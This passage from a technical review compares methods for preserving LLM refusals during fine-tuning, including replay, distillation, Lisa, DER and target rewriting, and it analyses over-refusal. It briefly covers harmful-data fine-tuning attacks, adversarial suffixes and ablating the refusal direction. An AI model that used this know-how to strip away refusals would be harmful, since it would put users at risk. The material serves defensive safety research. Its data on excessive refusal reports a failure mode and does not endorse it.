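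At first, both signals make a refusal more likely. Distillation stops raising the probability of "Sorry" once it returns to 0.5, because the model then matches the original model again. Cross-entropy keeps raising it, but more weakly as the probability approaches 1. With both terms at full strength, their effects balance at about 0.685.

The two methods also differ on a harmless request that the aligned model tends to refuse. If the stored answer is helpful, cross-entropy trains the model to help, while distillation restores the unwanted refusal. Both methods train the model toward nearly the same behavior only when the aligned model already gives the stored answer almost every time.

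### DER on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues compared DER with a wide range of other methods, using the Llama 2 7B model that they had aligned themselves on WildJailbreak. They used safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. With harmless data, DER kept ASR below 1% on all three tasks, at a small cost in task performance:

| Task | ASR, task-only | ASR, DER | Task score, task-only | Task score, DER |
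|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K arithmetic | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Classifying film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 18.9% |

These results show that replay works, but not that distillation is the reason. Refresh Learning replays the stored refusals with cross-entropy after a brief "unlearning" step on each batch. Its ASR was 0.2% or lower on every task, although its accuracy on film reviews fell to 87.3%. The harmless-data comparison doesn't include plain supervised replay, which would have been the most useful baseline.

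Distillation also looked good because of the starting model. The replay examples came from that model's alignment data, so it had already learned to give answers like the stored ones. Matching its logits was therefore much the same as training on the stored answers.

### Harmful examples in the task data

Companies that fine-tune models for customers also have to guard against harmful examples in the uploaded data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed *Lisa*, a defence that alternates between safety and task training instead of mixing them. By default, the model trains for 100 steps on safety examples, then 900 on the customer's data, and repeats.

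Alternating alone has a weakness. During the long task phase, the weights can move so far that the next short safety phase doesn't repair the damage. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the weights at the end of the previous phase. If f is the safety loss, h the task loss and w the weights, the two phases minimise

f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_task‖² and h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_safety‖²,

where w_task and w_safety are the weights at the end of the last task phase and the last safety phase. A larger ρ allows less movement.

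Huang and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 7B model that they had aligned with BeaverTails, then fine-tuned on film reviews with 10% replaced by harmful examples. The share of harmful answers was 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 49.0% with alternation alone and 40.2% with the full method, so most of the reduction came from the penalty. Without any safety examples, the penalty gave an average of 32.5% harmful answers across several shares of harmful data, compared with 39.6% for the full method. But using the penalty alone also lowered task accuracy from about 95% to 87%, because the model couldn't change enough to learn the task properly.

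An ASR of 40% is hardly a success, but this model had little safety to protect. Even training on the safety data alone left 34.0% of its answers harmful. Lisa looks much better in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, whose starting model was safer. Here 10% of the training data were harmful in every condition:

| Method | ASR, arithmetic | ASR, reviews | ASR, code | Over-refusal, arithmetic | Over-refusal, reviews | Over-refusal, code |
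|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Plain mixing (supervised replay) | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |

DER had a lower ASR than plain mixing on every task, though by only half a point on film reviews. Over-refusal was much higher with DER than in a model that complied with nearly everything. The comparison omits the aligned model's over-refusal rate, so DER may have added those refusals or merely preserved them. It also omits the rate for plain mixing, so we can't tell which method better balances low ASR against over-refusal.

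DER's ASR stayed low as the share of harmful examples in the data rose. With 30% harmful examples in the arithmetic data, it was 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 84.8% for task-only fine-tuning. DER also reduced ASR on two other models trained on arithmetic with harmful examples, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. Lisa did better than DER on Gemma (0.6%) but worse on Mistral (19.5%).

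Two baselines did less well. A-GEM, which projects the gradients, had an ASR of 6.8% to 16.6%, and SafeLoRA, which projects the weights, had an ASR of 24.4% to 72.4%.

Learning without Forgetting seems to beat DER on over-refusal. It uses no safety examples and keeps the model's final hidden states on the task data close to the aligned model's. With 10% harmful data, its ASR was between 2.1% and 4.3% and its over-refusal was at most 3.0%. With 20% harmful data, its ASR rose to 55.6%. The three ASR figures at 10% exactly match those for harmless data, which suggests a copying error, so the good result at 10% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

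Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the two signals more directly in *SafeGrad*. They trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on film reviews with 10% harmful examples, using a KL penalty on the model's probabilities instead of squared error on its logits. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of the model's answers were harmful under the KL penalty, compared with 31.5% when it learned the stored answers by cross-entropy. The gap was smaller with 100 safety examples (4.4% against 11.7%), though that run appears to have used 20% harmful data.

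Yi and colleagues attribute this to how much the model can learn from each example. A stored answer identifies one correct token at each position, while the aligned model's probabilities provide information about every token. That would matter most when there are few examples. Both versions used gradient projection, so the result may not hold for ordinary replay. Yi and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal. Distillation roughly doubled GPU memory use, from 14.4 to 27.7 gigabyte-hours, because they ran the frozen original model at every step. Saving that model's logits in advance avoids most of the increase.

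### Testing the two signals separately

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (October 2026) found that training on stored answers was safer than distillation (training on the original model's probabilities), contrary to what the results so far suggest. They trained with each signal alone, with both and with neither. Their task data were harmless, and the full comparison covers three of their six task orders.

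The replay buffer came from WildJailbreak and stayed the same throughout. It contained 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that were written to look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the aligned model already refused and harmless ones that it already helped with. For each task, they mixed all 500 examples with the 5,000 task examples and trained for three passes.

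Adding replay examples also changes the batches and increases the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032, and either change might affect safety by itself. To test this, the researchers ran a matched control in which the replay examples kept their usual places in the batches but contributed nothing to the loss. The results were close to those of ordinary task-only fine-tuning, so the replay losses must account for nearly all of the effect.

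The table gives averages over the three orders:

| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, XSTest over-refusal | Mistral, OR-Bench-hard over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, XSTest over-refusal | Llama, OR-Bench-hard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Task-only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Task-only, matched control | 71.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
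| ER (stored answers) | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| DER (stored logits) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| DER++ (both) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

As expected from the three-token example, distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless OR-Bench-hard prompts. The pattern was the same on three other sets of harmful requests.

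Mistral's faults persisted because distillation trains a model to match the original model's probabilities, which doesn't make it safer than the original. Bad examples in the buffer weren't the cause, since the aligned model had refused every harmful request there. A developer can therefore use distillation to preserve a model's good behavior but not to correct its faults.

Supervised replay changed Mistral's behaviour far more, even though the model already refused the buffer's harmful requests. Learning to give those refusals more reliably, and in the dataset's words, somehow led it to refuse many requests it had previously answered. This fits poorly with the finding of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that models gain most from refusals they don't yet give. Such refusals may well teach more per example, but familiar ones can clearly still help when the training signal is strong enough.

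The drawback was over-refusal, which rose about fivefold for Mistral on OR-Bench-hard. Llama's rate on this test was so high to begin with that most of the effect doesn't show. It is clearer on XSTest, where Llama's rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. For Llama, supervised replay looks like a worse tradeoff than distillation. It prevented about nine more harmful answers out of 240 but caused about 51 more refusals on 250 safe prompts.

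None of this showed up in the task scores. Mistral's code score, for instance, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. A developer who looked only at ASR and task performance would pick supervised replay for Mistral and miss that the model refused most of the difficult harmless requests.

The contrast held across three random seeds in one task order. It also appeared on Gemma-2-9B, which was tested in a single order. On that model, supervised replay gave an ASR of 1.2%, and distillation gave 2.1%, the same as before fine-tuning. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with supervised replay and to 82.4% with distillation. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

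The conflict with the earlier experiments is probably less serious than it looks. Alssum and colleagues distilled from a model they had trained to refuse, whereas Mistral's official version complied with half of the harmful requests. The earlier comparisons also included harmful examples in the task data, which keep training the model to comply, so returning it to a safe starting point is already a large improvement.

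### Combining the signals

DER++ falls between the other two on Mistral. Compared with supervised replay, it raises ASR from 1.0% to 7.1% and reduces over-refusal on XSTest from 28.0% to 17.3%. On the harder OR-Bench test, over-refusal falls only from 66.4% to 60.5%. The combination works better on Llama, where XSTest over-refusal falls from 24.9% to 10.5% and ASR hardly changes.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated whether the two effects simply add up. Their interaction is the effect of adding supervised replay when distillation is present, minus its effect when distillation is absent:

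(DER++ − DER) − (ER − task-only).

For Mistral's ASR, the interaction is (7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6) = −39.6 + 68.6 = +29.0 percentage points. Supervised replay lowered ASR by 68.6 points on its own, but by only 39.6 when distillation was also used. For Llama, the interaction is (1.4 − 4.9) − (1.2 − 38.3) = +33.6 points. Using the matched control raises the interaction slightly, to +30.6 points for Mistral and +37.0 for Llama.

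Most of the apparent interference between the two signals arises because an ASR can't fall below zero. If the effects on Mistral had added up, DER++ would have had an ASR of 46.7 − 68.6 = −21.9%. Even an ASR of zero would have produced an interaction of +21.9 points on Mistral and +32.2 on Llama. The limit at zero therefore explains all but 7.1 points of the interaction on Mistral and 1.4 on Llama.

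Over-refusal is more informative because it was far from any limit on XSTest. If the separate effects simply added up, Mistral would have refused about 33% of the time and Llama about 26%. The actual rates were 17.3% for Mistral and 10.5% for Llama. Distillation therefore limits the unwanted refusals that supervised replay causes, at least on the easier of the two tests.

Changing the buffer also helps. On Mistral, in two task orders, the researchers replaced the 70:30 mixture of harmful and harmless requests with an even one while keeping 500 examples in total. The results below are for DER++:

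| Last task | Buffer | ASR | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench-hard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Python code | 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Science questions | 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Science questions | 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

The even buffer lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6. Adding distillation lowered over-refusal by less on the same test. The even buffer has 100 fewer refusals and 100 more helpful answers, so either change could have caused the drop. Even with this buffer, Mistral still refused about half of the prompts, nearly four times its original rate.

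### The refusal direction is a poor guide to safety

A developer might hope to check refusals by examining the model's hidden states instead of testing it on thousands of prompts. Earlier research found that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one direction in the hidden states. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts at the same layer. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifts during fine-tuning, especially early on, and suggests that the drift may be one cause of lost safety. If so, the best replay method should be the one that changes this direction least.

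Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the original model's, where 1 means no change. They also removed each fine-tuned model's refusal direction from its hidden states and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 harmful prompts that they hadn't used to find the direction.

| Training | Mistral, similarity | Mistral, ASR | Llama, similarity | Llama, ASR | Llama, refusals lost on removal |
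|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Task-only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

Similarity to the original shows whether the model has changed, but not whether it has become safer. The direction turned by almost the same amount in Mistral's most dangerous version (0.737) and its safest (0.718). It hardly turned with either DER or DER++, yet the model trained with one method complied with more than six times as many harmful requests as the model trained with the other.

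On Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay (last column). The stored answers seem to have taught Llama to refuse in some way that this direction doesn't capture, possibly because WildJailbreak's refusals begin in more varied ways than Llama's own. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that more varied refusal openings made refusals harder to remove in this way, though only in a one-billion-parameter model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they examined only one layer, and that the refusals might depend on another direction or on the same one elsewhere in the model. On Mistral the difference was much smaller, with 32% of refusals lost after distillation and 19% after supervised replay.

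### Whose answers the model copied

In the factorial study, supervised replay and distillation differed in both their loss and their training targets. Supervised replay trained the models on refusals from WildJailbreak, while distillation trained them to match their own original probabilities. Supervised replay caused more over-refusal, possibly because the cross-entropy loss keeps changing the model after it has recovered, because the wording of the answers was unfamiliar, or both.

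Even the distillation runs relied partly on text the model hadn't written. The researchers computed the aligned model's logits along the dataset's answers, so the stored logits describe how the model would continue somebody else's refusal at each token, rather than the refusal it would have written from scratch.

Replacing the dataset's refusals with the aligned model's own, and still training with cross-entropy, would separate the two explanations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado generated and stored the aligned model's answers when they chose the buffer, but used them only to filter the requests. Mistral's over-refusal should fall from 66.4% towards the 18.1% it had with distillation if the wording of the dataset's refusals caused the problem, and stay near 66.4% if the loss did.

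I expect a result somewhere in between. An answer to which the model already assigns high probability produces smaller updates, so the model's behaviour should change less. But the buffer would still contain one fixed refusal for each harmful request, and training with cross-entropy would keep raising the probability of those refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues saw over-refusal rise steeply after training on a model's own refusals alone, so using the model's own wording is not enough to prevent it.

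## Over-refusal caused by replay, and how to reduce it

A model trained to refuse advice on killing people may also refuse advice on killing weeds. Replaying refusals always carries this risk, even when the model generated them itself. Most of the evidence on why this happens comes from experiments that taught models to refuse, not from ones that preserved refusals while fine-tuning on a new task. The mechanism is probably the same in both cases, but the numbers may not carry over. The models in these experiments have about 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

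### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that training on refusals links those words to refusing too. They call the harmless parts refusal triggers, and extracted them by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then wrote three looser versions of each harmless request.

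The researchers trained an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which refused almost nothing to begin with. The table gives the share of these harmless requests that it refused:

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Also reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
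| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything here, so we can learn little about triggers in particular from that result. The last column is more informative. With 80% of the loss weight on harmless data, the model refused less often as the requests became less similar to its training examples. In a separate test on Llama 2, the ordinary questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers in hidden state than the ones it answered.

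Similar wording matters because of what it does to the gradients. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, consider a single training step on a harmful request x, with learning rate η. The logits for the first token of the model's answer to some other request x′ change by roughly

η × K(x′, x) × (target probabilities − current probabilities for x).

The bracketed term is the push from the stored answer, which raises the logit of a token like "Sorry" and lowers that of "Sure". K(x′, x) equals J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, where J lists how much each logit changes when each weight changes. K is large when the same weights control the answers to both requests, so much of the push carries over to x′, whereas the logits for x′ hardly change when different weights control them.

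Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 ordinary ones and 25 look-alikes, which are harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Harmful requests and look-alikes were highly similar throughout training, and learning refusals did little to separate them. Learning refusals also affected ordinary requests somewhat. The probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily rose to about 10% during this training.

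This doesn't explain why over-refusal persists when the training data also contains helpful answers to look-alikes. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason. For a given look-alike, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful requests, whose average gradient is g, changes m by about

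η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g,

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for training the model to refuse the look-alike or to help with it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, g resembled g_refuse more than g_help, so steps on harmful requests tended to tip look-alikes towards refusal. The gradients from different harmful requests also resembled one another, perhaps because refusals repeat the same phrases, so their effects added up. Gradients from harmless requests varied more.

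### Adding look-alikes with helpful answers

The simplest remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers, but a small number may not be enough. Lu and colleagues added 250 such prompts from XSTest to 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. On four other tests, average over-refusal fell from 28.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 22.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 18.3% for Llama-3-8B. Safety changed little for the two larger models and improved for the smallest.

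Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal much more with 100 look-alikes, mixed with only 200 refusals and 200 ordinary examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat's over-refusal fell from 73.5% to 34.0% on OR-Bench-hard, and its average on two tests that supplied none of the training data fell from 26.0% to 9.8%. However, its unsafe answers on one collection of harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 2.1%. The larger share of look-alikes may explain much of the difference in over-refusal results, since they made up 20% of this dataset and about 1% of the other. Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused too much to begin with, so it had more room to improve. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado likewise reduced over-refusal by raising the harmless share of their replay buffer from 30% to 50%.

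*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* provides the clearest test of equal proportions. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful requests, disguised with role-play and similar tricks, 64 times each. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The pool consisted of the 2,388 requests that drew both harmful and safe answers, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers as its training target.

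They trained one model on the hardest half of this pool and another on a random half. Two more models trained on the same halves plus an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with helpful answers that were also the model's own. In this table, the first two columns of results show harmful compliance and the last three show refusals of harmless prompts:

| Training data | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Jailbreak-like, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-like, WildGuardMix | Ordinary harmless prompts |
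|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

The harmless prompts reversed much of the increase in over-refusal, but not all of it, and raised ASR on WildJailbreak by 3 to 5 points. The loss of safety looks worse on WildGuardMix, where the random half with harmless prompts left the model slightly less safe than before any training (4.4% against 3.2%).

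Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the jump in over-refusal. Training the model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-like prompts only from 22.4% to 32.4%.

The three-billion-parameter Llama followed the same pattern but ended up worse. It refused 90% to 94% of the jailbreak-like prompts after training on harmful requests alone, and 52% to 73% with harmless prompts mixed in. With the mix, its ASR on WildJailbreak rose from about 1% to between 3.4% and 6.8%, still far below the 20.1% it started with.

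Choosing the hardest requests made the mixed models safer but also more likely to refuse jailbreak-like prompts. Developers who select replay examples by difficulty will therefore probably need more harmless look-alikes.

### Matching the harmless data to the refusals

Look-alikes from a public collection may share few words or subjects with the refusals in the buffer. Xue and colleagues therefore used the triggers themselves as training data, with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, again on the uncensored Llama-3-8B:

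| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (Koala), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench-hard, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

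The matched data did far better with about one-ninetieth as many examples, and ASR rose by only 2 to 7 points across three harmful test sets. But the Alpaca result seems unlikely to be typical. A model that has just trained on 22,000 helpful answers shouldn't refuse nearly every arithmetic problem. Lu and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data, and their models still answered most look-alikes. The weighting or training schedule may have given the refusals too much influence, which would exaggerate the advantage of matching. All of the scores also came from keyword searches.

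Even the matched data left over-refusal well above its starting level on most tests. The match apparently also has to be close. Using the versions with one detail dropped raised refusals of Koala questions from 21.1% to 54.6%, while lowering the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.0% to 3.5%. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small edit and should be replicated.

López-Ávila and colleagues tested a related idea on political persuasion. For each harmful request, they generated a harmless version on the same subject with a different purpose. Adding nearly 5,000 of these harmless versions to Qwen3-8B's training data cut its refusals of unseen ones from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful versions fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The test used 1,539 requests of each kind, so its results are much more precise than most of the others here, but it covers only political persuasion.

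For the safe twin prompts, the researchers used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior, instead of training it to copy helpful answers. This suited Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused safe prompts before fine-tuning. A model that already refuses too many safe prompts would need helpful answers as training targets.

Writing one twin per refusal takes very little work for a replay buffer of a few hundred refusals. A developer should check the twins by hand, since a careless rewrite can leave in some of the harmful intent.

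### Adding more general data

General data doesn't have to be specially written, but adding it lengthens training. Menezes and colleagues added refusals to their Brazilian model's training data without adding general data, and over-refusal rose to 50%. Increasing the general examples from 200 to 1,700 brought it down to 23.5%. The model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis, so they added more examples of that kind, and over-refusal fell to 11.8%.

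Their later scan varied only the share of general data. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| General data's share | General examples, approximately | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 780 | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 1,210 | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 1,820 | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 2,730 | 15 | 4 |

The test had too few prompts for the lower rows to support the researchers' preference for 40%. Each row also comes from one training run, and total training increased with the amount of general data, which may explain part of the effect. The model they released, with 48% general data, did well on a larger test, refusing 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones, but they didn't run the other mixtures on that test.

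Over-refusal also depends on which model writes the helpful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general prompts to their refusals, first with answers from another model and then with Qwen3-8B's own. The switch lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version of the training data and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. A classifier had checked only Qwen's answers, so the improvement may come partly from cleaner data.

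### Separating harmful requests from look-alikes

Contrastive training aims to reduce the similarity between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes inside the model. Before teaching any refusals, Lu and colleagues ran an extra training stage on 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful requests. They applied a loss to each request's hidden state at a middle layer, which pulls requests of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, with the strongest push on the pairs that are hardest to separate. They froze the later layers. The stage took less than a minute of GPU time per model.

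Afterwards, K between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes was much lower, and the usual refusal training caused less over-refusal. On the four tests outside the training data, average over-refusal fell from 18–28% to 9–12% across the three models. Safety dropped by one or two points on the larger two. General knowledge also declined, most clearly on Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another.

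These were base models. Chen and colleagues retested the method on three chat models, using the same kind of training data for every method. Over-refusal here is the average of the two tests that supplied no training data, and the unsafe rate comes from a collection of harmful requests:

| Training | Gemma-7B, over-refusal | Gemma-7B, unsafe | Llama-2-7B, over-refusal | Llama-2-7B, unsafe | Llama-2-13B, over-refusal | Llama-2-13B, unsafe |
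|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.7% | 2.5% | 26.0% | 0.2% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals, general data and look-alikes | 22.2% | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| Contrastive stage (Lu's method) | 17.4% | 4.7% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% | 2.1% |
| Gradient projection and contrastive loss | 12.3% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

On both Llama models, simply training on look-alikes did better than the contrastive stage. All three models also gave more unsafe answers with the contrastive stage. Chen and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method, with a training set of 500 examples, so their results may understate how well it can work. Still, a developer has little reason to try it before adding look-alikes.

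Their own method, in the last row, finds the ten main directions among the gradients from harmful requests. When the model trains on a look-alike, the method removes the part of the update along those directions and also applies a contrastive loss. Both parts seem to reduce over-refusal. On OR-Bench-hard, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 34.0% of prompts after ordinary training with look-alikes, 31.1% after adding only the contrastive loss, 28.1% after only removing those directions, and 23.0% with both. The method needs a separate gradient for each example, which is awkward in standard training code. Nobody has tested either contrastive method while a model learns an unrelated task.

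### Adjusting replay during training

The most elaborate remedy changes the amount of replay during training. In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) trained a small neural network, the controller, to do this. Every 50 steps, it uses the model's losses on each task so far, and their recent changes, to set each task's share of the next batches. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning over 200 complete fine-tuning sequences on a 410-million-parameter model, then used it unchanged on Llama-3-8B. Training the controller took about as much compute as 1.4 fine-tuning runs of the larger model.

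The controller earns reward for learning the current task, for avoiding losses on earlier ones, and for a balanced safety score:

S = share of harmful requests refused − γ × share of harmless requests refused.

The penalty γ sets how much a wrongful refusal counts. Without it, the controller could raise its reward by making the model refuse everything.

In one sequence, Llama learned from safety data first, then code, creative writing and mathematics:

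| Replay | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 58.7% | 10.9% |
| Fixed at 30% | 67.3% | 13.6% |
| Chosen by similarity between tasks | 74.8% | 12.8% |
| Learned controller | 81.2% | 11.7% |

The controller beat a fixed 30% replay rate on both correct refusals and over-refusal. Compared with a fixed 10% rate, it raised correct refusals by 22.5 points and over-refusal by less than one point. It replayed the most safety data just after the safety task, replayed less during code, and increased replay again during creative writing, when correct refusals began to fall.

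The balanced scores are harder to trust. Shihab and colleagues report a score of 85.3 for the controller on this sequence, but the formula only subtracts from the percentage of harmful requests refused, so the score can't exceed 81.2. They must have calculated it differently or used other test data. Removing the safety score from the reward lowered the average reported score from 85.8 to 78.4. Without separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, we can't tell whether the model refused fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones.

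A controller makes sense for a company that fine-tunes many models on long sequences of tasks. For a single job, a developer can get some of the same benefit by saving several checkpoints during training and calculating the score for each. López-Ávila and colleagues found that later checkpoints often refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers.

### Choosing between two models

The score can also settle a choice between finished models, as long as the developer picks γ with some care. Take the two eight-billion-parameter models from *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* that trained with added harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, the hardest-half model avoided harmful answers to 94.9% of harmful requests and refused 49.0% of the harmless ones. The random-half model scored 92.1% and 30.0%. Treating every avoided harmful answer as a correct refusal gives these scores,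 with two other options for comparison:

| Penalty γ | Hardest half | Random half | Starting model | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.12 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| 0.3 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 45.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 0 |

The two trained models tie when γ is 2.8/19.0, or about 0.15. The hardest-half model is better below that value, and the random-half model is better above it. A model that refuses everything would beat both trained models if γ were under 0.10, and so would the original starting model if γ were over about 0.47.

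A sensible γ depends on the requests the model will receive and on how bad each mistake is:

γ = (harmless look-alikes ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a harmful answer).

Suppose a service receives 30 look-alikes for every harmful request, and its owner considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Then γ is 0.3, and the random-half model is the better choice. If the owner considers a harmful answer 250 times as bad, γ is 0.12, and the hardest-half model is slightly better.

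The choice of harmless test prompts can matter more than γ. On ordinary harmless prompts, the hardest-half model refused 14.3% and the random-half model refused 16.7%. If those prompts are closer to what users send, the hardest-half model is better on both measures and is therefore the better choice at any penalty.

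## Rewriting the task's target answers in the model's own words

Target rewriting tries to make the task data less damaging to the model's refusals. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model rewrites each task answer in its own words, so that the training targets are closer to what it would have written anyway. Replay, by contrast, leaves the task data unchanged and adds refusal examples to offset the damage. If rewriting preserves more of the model's refusals, the developer can replay fewer refusal examples, which lowers the risk of over-refusal.

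Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, call it self-distillation fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. The developer shows the aligned model a question together with the dataset's answer, which the prompt labels as a reference, and asks for a response of its own that uses the reference as a guide.
2. If the task has checkable answers, a script compares the final answer in the new response with the dataset's.
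3. The new response replaces the dataset's answer if the two match. Otherwise the dataset's answer stays.
4. The developer fine-tunes on the questions and the chosen responses with the usual cross-entropy loss. The prompt no longer contains the reference, so the model has to learn to answer without it.

In one arithmetic problem, Lisa, Jack and Tommy earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the task is to find how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The dataset's answer gives three short calculations (60 × ½ = 30, 30 × ½ = 15, 30 − 15 = 15) and then the result. Llama-2-7b-chat's version opens with "Here is the response:" and joins the same calculations into sentences with "and", "so" and "therefore". Because both versions reach 15, the model's version replaces the dataset's. If the model had given a wrong result, such as Lisa's $30, the dataset's answer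 would have remained.

Open-ended answers change much more. Alpaca's single sentence naming three types of machine learning became a numbered list with a short paragraph on each. The published examples contain mistakes. One lists Tennessee as a city, an error the model copied from Dolly. Another gives the items at positions 1, 3 and 5 as the result of the Python slice a[1:3:2], which returns only the item at position 1. A third adds an explanation to a function call, although the instructions specified a single string. A script can't check open-ended answers like these, so a developer should read a sample of the rewrites before training on them.

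### How much of the lost safety came back

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on seven datasets with and without rewriting, then posed harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. They repeated the test with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that tend to break refusals. Before fine-tuning, 99.81% of the model's responses to the plain requests were safe, and 88.85% with the suffixes. The table gives the percentage of safe responses afterwards, and how much of the loss on plain requests rewriting recovered:

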